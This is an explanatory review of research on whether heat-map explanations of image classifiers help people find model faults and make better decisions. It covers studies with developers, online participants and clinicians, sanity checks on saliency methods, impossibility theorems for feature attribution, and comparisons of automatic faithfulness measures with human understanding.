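To understand a decision from a heat map, a viewer must find the bright area, recognise what it covers, decide which property of it mattered and guess the general rule. Finding a fault is often easier because the viewer can stop after the second step. If the map highlights snow in a photo that the classifier labelled "wolf", the viewer doesn't need to know whether the classifier responded to the whiteness or the texture, because no property of snow is a good reason to call an animal a wolf.

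This advantage disappears when the model looks at the right object but relies on the wrong property of it. For their study of developers, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues trained a bird classifier on photographs of pine grosbeaks that showed only the red males. The classifier learned to look for red and misclassified the yellow females. A heat map that highlights the red feathers seems reassuring, because feathers are a sensible feature to use. To find the fault, the viewer has to know that the females are yellow and wonder whether the classifier relied only on colour.

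A heat map is therefore more useful for finding faults when it highlights something suspicious than when it highlights the right object. If it highlights a copyright tag, someone can remove the tag and check whether the model's output changes. A map that highlights the right object doesn't suggest what to test, though the classifier may still depend on the object's colour, the blurred background or a tag that isn't in this picture.

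### How developers use the maps

Balayn and colleagues gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a classifier that recognised ten bird species and had several planted faults, such as identifying Gila woodpeckers by the cactus they sat on. The practitioners had SmoothGrad maps, a table of the classifier's errors, lists of the features it seemed to use, and notes on what a bird expert would look for. The results therefore apply to the whole set of tools rather than to heat maps alone.

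Two thirds of the practitioners found faults. The average was 3.5 faults with suitable remedies, though the charts leave out three experienced people who found fewer than two, because they didn't think that looking at features was the way to search. The lists were better for common faults, and the photographs and maps were better for rare ones. In one case, the lists showed that the classifier associated red with pine grosbeaks, and the picture showed that it had mistaken one goldfinch for a pine grosbeak because the lighting made part of the image look red.

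Practitioners who didn't know much about birds found the maps hard to interpret and turned to the written features for help. They also made several mistakes in reasoning:

- They concentrated on wrong answers and often forgot that a right answer can rest on a bad feature, like the cactus.
- Some assumed that whatever a map highlighted for a right answer must be a good feature, and that the features behind wrong answers must be bad.
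- Some formed a theory from very few pictures, did not check it and proposed a remedy for a fault that wasn't there.

After a few pictures, one participant decided that the classifier relied too much on colour, and found support for this in pictures of other species. The participant stopped there, without working out which colours and species were affected or looking for other possible faults. Stopping early is a natural risk of searching by eye, but a single case doesn't show how common it is.

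In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five engineers who use heat maps in their work. The engineers valued the maps but found it exhausting to search them for faults. One wanted to check every map but in practice looked only at those for misclassified pictures, or even fewer. Another had a classifier with more than 4,000 classes and could examine only a few major ones. A third compared judging a model by such examples to "cherry picking", because nobody can tell from a few odd maps whether they reflect a pattern or noise.

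Finding a fault did not necessarily help the engineers fix it. One recalled that the heat maps for a model's mistakes were "totally unreasonable" but not insightful, because nothing in them suggested what to change.

Several tools are meant to make the search for faults more systematic. *Shared Interest* (2022) describes scores that let analysts sort and rank pictures by how well the model's reasoning matches people's. Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interactivity x Explainability* that static explanations can be hard to use, and they explore interactive ones.

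Sun and colleagues built DeepFuse, a tool that detects the objects in the highlighted areas and groups the pictures by object. A developer checking a gender classifier can go through all the maps that highlight a bicycle, mark the areas the model should have used instead, and retrain it. In a two-day study, all 12 experienced developers produced a more accurate model with DeepFuse than existing techniques did. The retraining may have contributed as much to this result as the easier search. The tool recognises only 80 kinds of object, so it would not list a blurred background or a strip of blue padding.

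## Do heat maps improve the decisions people make with a model's help?

A model's output often helps people make decisions, but adding a heat map usually improves those decisions little. Heat maps also tend to make people accept the output more readily, which is useful only if the output is right. In some cases, though, heat maps have helped eye doctors with signs of disease that they often miss, and helped novices learn to tell similar categories apart.

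### Guessing ages from faces

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran a randomised trial in which 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs. People and neural networks are both fairly good at this but often disagree, so each could correct the other's mistakes.

Everyone who had a network's help saw predictions from the same good network, whatever map came with them. The trial could therefore separate the effect of a bad map from the effect of a bad prediction. There were three kinds of map:

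- Real maps, which Integrated Gradients computed for the good network, mostly highlighted the area around the eyes and lines on the face.
- Maps from a faulty network often highlighted the background as well as the face. The researchers had trained this network on photographs in which the brightness of the background depended on the person's age.
- Placebo maps highlighted a random area near the edge of the photograph.

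| What people saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and faulty network's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and placebo map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Prediction from "Pat", a cartoon robot | 8.0 | – |

The predictions made people more accurate, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. The trial had a 93 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one year, so the maps are unlikely to have had a large effect. The real maps had a small advantage, but giving the network a name and a face had at least as large an effect.

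The maps did not significantly affect trust either, which the researchers measured by how close people's guesses were to the network's predictions. One person who had seen placebo maps noticed that they missed the face, but added that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". That was sensible in this trial, because the predictions were equally good with every kind of map and the participants knew how accurate the network was. It is more worrying that people rated maps highlighting the wallpaper as almost as reasonable as maps highlighting the face.

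General advice improved people's guesses more than maps of single photographs did. Participants who saw no predictions but received a summary of the facial regions that mattered most to the network improved their guesses by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for people who saw the predictions. Real maps without predictions had a small, insignificant effect. This fits the earlier finding that a general list of words helped people manipulate a language model, while highlights in single reviews did not.

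### Varied photographs and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 online participants to decide whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Half the participants judged photographs from 1,000 varied classes, many of them everyday objects, and the other half judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. Before each photograph, participants saw a short definition of the network's label and three examples of that class.

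All participants saw the network's confidence score, and most also saw one of four aids. Two were heat maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small areas that best preserve the class score. The third was a placebo map that marked the most eye-catching object without using the network. The fourth was a set of three training photographs from the predicted class that the network treated as most similar.

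The network was right about only a third of the photographs. Another third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the network fail. The first two columns below cover all the photographs, and the last two cover only the unaltered dogs:

| What people saw besides the label | Correct, varied classes | Correct, dogs | Right dog labels accepted | Wrong dog labels rejected |
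|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Placebo map | 72.1% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On the varied classes, people did not do significantly better with either kind of heat map than with the placebo, but they did better with the similar photographs than with either Grad-CAM or the placebo. On dogs, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or similar photographs than with the confidence score alone.

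The last two columns suggest why. Every aid except the placebo made people accept more labels, whether the labels were right or wrong. With Extremal Perturbation, people accepted 3.9 percentage points more of the right labels but rejected 9.2 points fewer of the wrong ones. If the network is right about a share p of the photographs, the maps change people's accuracy by

3.9p − 9.2(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above about 0.70. The network was right far less often than that in the experiment, but in ordinary use it labels about 77 per cent of dog photographs correctly. The harm found with dog photographs therefore depends partly on how many difficult ones the researchers chose.

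Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people's decisions would be on an ordinary mix of unaltered photographs. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepted a label whenever the network's confidence was high enough. On the varied classes, the rule would be right 80.8 per cent of the time. People with confidence scores would do 4 points better, and people with heat maps 6 to 8 points better. The maps seem to help here, but placebo maps gave a gain within the same range, so the benefit may not come from information about the network. On dogs, the rule would be right 81.1 per cent of the time, and only people shown similar photographs would beat it, at 82.9 per cent.

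Familiarity with the subject probably explains much of the contrast. Most people can tell a bucket from a cauldron, so they can correct some of the network's mistakes. But few know how a Gordon setter differs from a Bernese mountain dog, and a map that highlights the animal's body doesn't show them the difference. A small follow-up with machine-learning researchers found no sign that technical knowledge makes up for this weakness. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for the six who used similar photographs.

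### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tasks for comparing different kinds of explanation, tested whether people can recognise a wrong prediction from the explanation alone. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each. They mainly used photographs of 200 bird species and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than on what they knew about birds.

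Two of the four methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so it can show how much each patch contributed. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are networks that match parts of the bird with parts of training photographs. ProtoTree does this in a sequence of yes-or-no steps.

In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

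| Bird photographs | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct species chosen from four, network right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Correct species chosen from four, network wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

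With Grad-CAM, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Comparing four maps helped them a lot when the network was right, but when it was wrong they did no better than guessing. Even then, they could identify the species the network had chosen 53.6 per cent of the time. The maps apparently gave people some idea of which answer the network had chosen, but not whether it was correct. With photographs from varied classes, people using Grad-CAM chose the correct class 51.2 per cent of the time when the network was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong.

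Kim and colleagues attribute participants' belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already assumes. The study cannot show that the explanations caused this belief, because it had no group without explanations. Participants may have believed the predictions because they expected a computer to be right. A group without explanations would have had nothing to judge, since the species names were hidden.

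Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raise further objections, mainly about the two part-matching methods. They argue that people interpret fine-grained rating scales in different ways, and that HIVE presented the matched parts in a way that did not follow the networks' reasoning. These objections matter most for comparisons between the methods, and they don't explain why people using Grad-CAM failed to choose the correct species when the network was wrong.

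Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 per cent more accurate in a low-risk use, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 per cent more accurate in a high-risk one, such as driving. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after they learned their scores.

### How a sensible map makes a wrong answer convincing

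Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. One of the photographs in the study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how a heat map can encourage it. The picture was of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, and the network labelled it "lorikeet", which is a kind of parrot. A viewer might reason as follows:

1. The network has labelled the bird a lorikeet, and the viewer isn't sure what a lorikeet looks like.
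2. The heat map highlights the bird rather than the branch or the sky.
3. A competent classifier would look at the bird, so the network seems to be working properly.
4. The label is therefore probably right.

The third step is reasonable, but the fourth hardly follows from it. The network would also have used the bird if it had labelled the picture "bee-eater" or "kingfisher", so a highlighted bird is poor evidence for any one of these labels. A map that highlighted the sky would have been a useful warning, but the network can still be wrong in many other ways when the map highlights the bird.

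In HIVE, people shown Grad-CAM heat maps found 72.4 per cent of right predictions convincing and 67.2 per cent of wrong ones, which suggests that a convincing map should raise their confidence only slightly. If a network identifies 70 out of every 100 birds correctly, people would be convinced by about 51 right predictions (0.724 × 70) and 20 wrong ones (0.672 × 30). About 72 per cent of those 71 convincing predictions would be right, compared with 70 per cent of all predictions. Anyone whose confidence rises by more than that difference is relying on the map too much.

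Müller's review also found, across studies, that maps helped people judge a picture only when the model was right. Highlighted text has a similar weakness. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. A model classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. Because the highlighted words are positive, a reader who looks only at them will agree with the model's mistake.

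But accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and a model 99.999 per cent, the person should follow the model when in doubt, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to ask whether people follow the model when it is more likely than they are to be right. By that standard, a heat map that leads people to accept more of the model's answers can be useful if the model is much more accurate than they are, although telling them how accurate it is might have the same effect. Such a map is most dangerous when the model is less accurate than usual and nobody knows it.

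### Doctors and medical images

In the experiments below, most of the benefit to doctors came from the model's output, even though doctors should be better than lay people at using a heat map because they know what a lesion looks like.

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The doctors worked without help, with a neural network's grades, or with the grades and a heat map. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), apparently an earlier summary of the same project, gives figures for nine doctors and the exact grade of the disease.

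In a larger study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians were given descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause. Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without help. For the next six, they saw a standard model's predictions for three patients and a systematically biased model's predictions for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

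In a third experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map (described in a review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*).

| Measure | No help | Model's output | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease: patients with moderate or worse disease detected | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
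| Eye disease: patients without it correctly cleared | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Eye disease: exact grade, diseased eyes only (earlier summary) | 47.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |
| Respiratory failure: accuracy with the standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure: accuracy with the biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans: accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

In the eye study, adding maps to the grades hardly changed how many patients the doctors detected or cleared. Based on the study's figures, doctors who saw the maps as well as the grades would find about one more case and raise about five more false alarms among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had moderate or worse disease. Differences this small may be due to chance. Sayres and colleagues conclude that for most photographs the grades with maps were only as effective as the grades alone.

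Grades with maps made doctors more accurate for patients who had the disease and less accurate for patients who did not, a difference that the averages don't show. In their summary, Taly and colleagues add that maps helped most when the network was uncertain about a diseased eye, when the photograph was poor, or when the eye had features that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment.

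Graders were more confident with the model's help, but they also took longer. They got faster with practice under all three conditions, especially with maps, so some of the extra time may have gone into learning to read the maps. Greater confidence is good only if accuracy improves to match, and accuracy fell for healthy eyes.

The respiratory study matters for policy because regulators had recently called for explanations as a protection against models' errors. The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, and the 2.2-point difference was not significant. The confidence interval for the benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations might have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse, but they are very unlikely to have prevented all of it. The patients were written cases in a survey, and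 clinicians might look more carefully at an X-ray when a real person's treatment depends on it.

The neurosurgeons' improvement also came almost entirely from the predictions. They gained a further 0.8 points with heat maps, which was not significant. Practice may have contributed to the gains, since the surgeons worked through the conditions in a fixed order.

The most realistic evidence in the review comes from a trial in an emergency department, where 45 doctors received a model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. The trial can't show whether they distrusted the model, had no time to use it or already knew the answer.

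Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025 and found 51 in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images. At first sight their totals are encouraging:

| What the studies measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
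| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions are weaker evidence than they appear. One comes from the study of neurosurgeons, in which the maps gave no significant benefit beyond the predictions. The review also covers explanations other than heat maps, and it found clearer links to better decisions for those based on examples or concepts. The median study had ten clinicians, and only eight studies had a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

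Few studies checked whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes, and their results were poor. In one, clinicians followed the model in 86 per cent of the cases that researchers had chosen because the model got them wrong. Both positive results came from systems designed to stop clinicians from accepting the model's answers uncritically. One system gave clinicians contrasting explanations, so they had to weigh one answer against another.

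### When an explanation lets people check the answer

Fok and Weld offer a general account of these mixed results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the model's answer is correct, and that knowing how the model reached the answer isn't enough.

Their main example is a maze. A model predicts whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and it is sometimes wrong. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the model or solve the maze. If the model also draws its route, the person can follow the line in a few seconds to see whether it crosses a wall, which is faster than finding a route themselves.

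This kind of checking can make a person and a model better together than either is alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Suppose a model is right with probability m, and a person working alone is right with probability h. If the person can recognise every right answer and solves the remaining problems without help, their joint accuracy is

m + (1 − m) × h

Fok and Weld apply this to a model that is right only 10 per cent of the time and a person who is right 80 per cent of the time. Together they are right 82 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), so even a bad model helps a little if its answers are easy to check. The formula assumes that the problems the model gets wrong are no harder for the person than the others.

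Most heat maps don't allow such a check. Highlighting a dog doesn't show which breed it is, and highlighting the praise in a film review doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the film. Maps can expose an obvious fault, such as a lung-cancer classifier relying on a mark outside the lung. But spotting the fault may not help with the decision, because a model can give the right answer for a bad reason. Someone who rejects the answer still has to make the diagnosis unaided.

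To support the argument, the paper lists 29 results from earlier experiments with many kinds of explanations. Twenty-one showed no complementary performance, and none of the explanations in them allowed verification. Three more showed complementary performance with or without explanations. The remaining five showed complementary performance with explanations, all of which allowed verification. One of these explanations was the route through a maze, and two others were passages people could use to check the answer to a factual question.

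The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. The match would be more convincing if other people had judged which explanations allow verification before seeing how well they worked. Complementary performance is also a high standard. The respiratory study would count as a failure if the model alone was more accurate than the clinicians were with its help, even though its predictions improved their diagnoses.

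The experiments with images mostly fit the argument. Viewers could check the network's label against three photographs of lorikeets, because lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. Similar photographs helped with the varied classes but did not help people spot wrong labels on dogs, probably because examples of the wrong breed looked almost the same as the dog being labeled. Whether people can use an explanation to check a label therefore depends on what they can see and already know, as well as on the type of explanation.

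The eye study suggests that a heat map can sometimes let people check the model's answer too. If a map highlights a faint laser scar, an ophthalmologist can look at that spot and recognise it. For diseased eyes, doctors who saw the network's grades and heat maps chose the exact grade 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for the network alone and 47.5 per cent for doctors without help. That looks like complementary performance, though the margins of error for the doctors were over 5 points.

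Such a check can show that something is there, but not that it is absent. A valid route through the maze proves that there is a way out, but a faulty route doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a doctor can confirm a lesion by looking where the map is bright, but can't use a bright area to confirm that the rest of the retina is healthy. This may be why the maps helped with diseased eyes and did harm with healthy ones, where a highlighted spot could make a harmless feature look suspicious. The published summaries do not test this explanation.

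### Heat maps as teaching aids

Over-reliance is less of a problem when heat maps are used for teaching, because the learner also sees the correct label. The heat map then only has to direct attention to the part that distinguishes the categories, and the learner can compare that part across several examples. Nguyen and colleagues mention an early case, a 2018 experiment by Oisin Mac Aodha and others on teaching people to distinguish butterflies. Teaching was also one of the exceptions in Müller's review.

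Learners who take a test afterwards must judge new pictures themselves, so they can't do well just by accepting a model's answers. Fok and Weld suggest that people might also learn from models that outperform them, if the explanations convey the patterns the models have found. A heat map can do this for a spot on a butterfly's wing, which learners can see once they know where to look. It is less likely to work for a difference that remains hard to see or describe even when the map highlights the right area.

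## Would more faithful maps be easier to understand?

A heat map can misrepresent what the model computes, and even an accurate map may not show viewers what they want to know. Making maps more faithful to the model would fix only the first problem. There is little evidence that people learn most from the maps that score highest for faithfulness.

### Maps of scrambled networks

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map of its decisions should change if random numbers replace those weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps do change. They scrambled the weights of trained networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original.

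The maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed, even when all of the network's weights were random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the way back through the network, which produces crisp maps that resemble line drawings. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM maps, failed in the same way. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change.

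The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a photographed bird remained visible much longer. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel and the baseline, so the map still shows parts of the photograph. A viewer who sees only the strength of the scores could mistake a map of a randomized network for a sensible explanation.

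In another check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95 per cent of them but could only guess on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape had been the reason for the answer. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model. An edge detector would outline a bird whatever the network had learned, even though the outline looks like a good reason to answer "bird".

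### Objections to the checks

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that the scrambling test is a poor way to rank methods. Several of them developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which does badly on the test. In their experiments, LRP and Guided Backpropagation changed less under scrambling than gradient maps did. But both clearly beat gradient maps and Integrated Gradients when the researchers covered parts of 1,000 photographs and recorded the effect on the network's output.

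One reason is that noise can improve a method's result on the test. The test measures how similar two maps are, and less similar maps get a better result. Two patterns of random dots are hardly similar, so a useless method that drew random dots would get an excellent result. Gradient maps are noisy, which may improve their results too.

The other reason is that scrambling a network's top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the higher layers can't use it, whatever their weights are. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark before and after scrambling.

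The two-input network with h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows this exactly. Suppose that scrambling the top layer changes the output from y = h₁ + h₂ to

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

where w₁ and w₂ are random. For the input (1, 3), h₂ is still 0. The gradients are now 2w₁ and w₁ instead of 2 and 1, and the LRP scores are 2w₁ and 3w₁ instead of 2 and 3. Once software has removed the signs and rescaled the colours, each map looks the same as before. Both methods would fail the test, although both sets of scores are correct.

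The result also depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network.

Binder and colleagues still accept scrambling the weights as a yes-or-no test of whether a map depends on them at all, which is reasonable. Their point about intact lower layers does not defend a map that stays the same when every layer is random, though the two-object pictures suggest that even Guided Backpropagation depends on the model in some tasks.

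Researchers still draw stronger conclusions from the test than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that scrambling greatly changed the maps of a new image classifier, and takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. Maps of random dots would also have changed, so the change alone doesn't show which regions the model uses.

### Questions that relevance scores cannot answer

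Even a correctly computed score may not answer the viewer's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every attribution method with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline.
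- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

Both properties sound desirable, but completeness causes trouble even with a single feature. Suppose three models score loan applications by income alone. The baseline is an income of 20,000, and the applicant earns 50,000:

| Model | Output at 20,000 | Output at 50,000 | Relevance of income | Output at 55,000 |
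|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Rises until 40,000, then falls | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Rises until 45,000, then stays level | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Completeness requires the relevance to be 0.30 in all three cases. But earning another 5,000 would help the applicant under one model, hurt them under another and make no difference under the third. The gradient would distinguish the three models, because it depends only on how the output changes near 50,000.

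The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. An all-black baseline usually meets this condition. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that behave in each of the ways the user wants to tell apart and whose outputs can vary freely elsewhere. ReLU networks of a reasonable size meet this second condition.

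Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores of one input is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a rule must decide whether a model depends on a certain feature, its guaranteed accuracy when the model does and its guaranteed accuracy when the model doesn't add up to at most 1. Guessing already reaches that total, whether by tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or by always answering "yes" (1 + 0).

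Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to the common questions of which way to change a feature to get a better decision, as in the loan example, and whether a model depends on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. The theorem doesn't prevent someone from using the scores only to divide the difference from the baseline among the features.

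A guarantee has to cover the worst case, which trained networks might not resemble. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of five sets of tabular data and three sets of images, and tried to answer both questions from the scores. Answers based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. But the image tests concerned single pixels, whereas people looking at a heat map are more likely to wonder about a watermark or an ear.

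Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a feature more directly, by changing it and running the model again. They give a formula for how often this works on a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. If changing one pixel by up to 5 per cent can move the output by 1 per cent, five random trials would reveal it about 92 per cent of the time. For ten pixels together, a similar result takes roughly 20,000 trials. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed far fewer trials when they cut out the copyright tag, because their heat maps had already suggested what to remove.

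A more recent theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), shows that when features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which a computer has checked, relies on the fact that equally good models can use the features differently. If one model relies on the left half of a stripe and another on the right half, a faithful ranking must change from model to model, so it cannot be stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two halves unranked. A developer who retrains a network may therefore get a different map, even though neither map is wrong.

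### Agreement with radiologists

Researchers often judge heat maps by comparing them with outlines that experts have drawn. In one large comparison, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, such as lung lesions and enlarged hearts. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The researchers then compared the outlines with maps from seven attribution methods.

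Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but it did worse than the radiologists. On average, its maps overlapped with the reference outlines 24 per cent less than the other radiologists' outlines did, and the maps' brightest points fell inside the reference outlines 29 per cent less often. It had the most trouble with small or irregular findings. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76 per cent lower than the radiologists'.

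These figures matter to a doctor who wants the map to show where a lesion is, but they don't measure faithfulness. The network was very good at recognising support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, yet Grad-CAM's brightest point was on the device only 36 per cent of the time. Grad-CAM may have misrepresented what the network relied on, or its grid may have been too coarse for a thin tube. But the network may also have relied on something else that tends to appear in X-rays of patients with such devices.

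Some descriptions of the goal combine faithfulness to the model with agreement with human reasoning. *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of tests for heat maps, evaluates whether they highlight the regions that influence a prediction, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". No map can do both when a network relies on a shortcut, because the regions that influence its prediction are not the ones a person would use.

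The standards also gave conflicting results in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*. In a version of the insertion test on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than a random mask's 0.683. Yet its maps looked more focused than those of the top scorer, a variant of Integrated Gradients that scored 0.735. The paper recommends caution about the test, partly because a related measure matched the visual impression. But the focused maps, rather than the test, may have been misleading.

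### Do automatic measures predict what people learn?

Colin and colleagues found that more faithful maps were no more useful for predicting a network's output. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) examined the question more broadly in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, using seven automatic measures, questionnaires and two tests of ability.

The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology. Each saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 classes, such as "ostrich", they studied three photographs and the maps for those photographs. They then estimated what percentage of photographs in the class the network classified correctly, and predicted whether it would classify each of six more photographs correctly.

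| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanations (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (out of 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the network (out of 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

The ratings did not differ significantly, but people's performance did. The group with Grad-CAM maps estimated the network's accuracy better than the other two groups. They also made fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group, but their lead over the Guided Backpropagation group was not significant. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best.

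The automatic measures produced a different winner:

| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion test | Higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion test | Lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity (agreement between scores and effects when pixels return) | Higher | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | Lower | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy (how widely the relevance is spread) | Lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
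| Change in the map when the input changes slightly | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Share of the relevance inside a box around the object | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven measures, including two of the three for faithfulness. But its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network, so the tests of faithfulness contradict both one another and the results with people.

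Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. Of 21 comparisons, 12 were significant, but only five went in the expected direction. People made better estimates when Guided Backpropagation and LIME maps had better deletion scores, and when Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps had a greater share of their relevance inside the box. But they also made better estimates when Grad-CAM or LIME maps were less stable, which is hard to explain.

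The individual links are weak evidence because there were only 12 classes, so each measure had only 12 values for each kind of map, however many people took part. If the network's accuracy on ostriches was easy to guess for some unrelated reason, every measure on which the ostrich maps scored well would appear to predict understanding. The two measures of conciseness also rank the three methods in opposite orders, so the paper's interpretation of one of them may be backwards.

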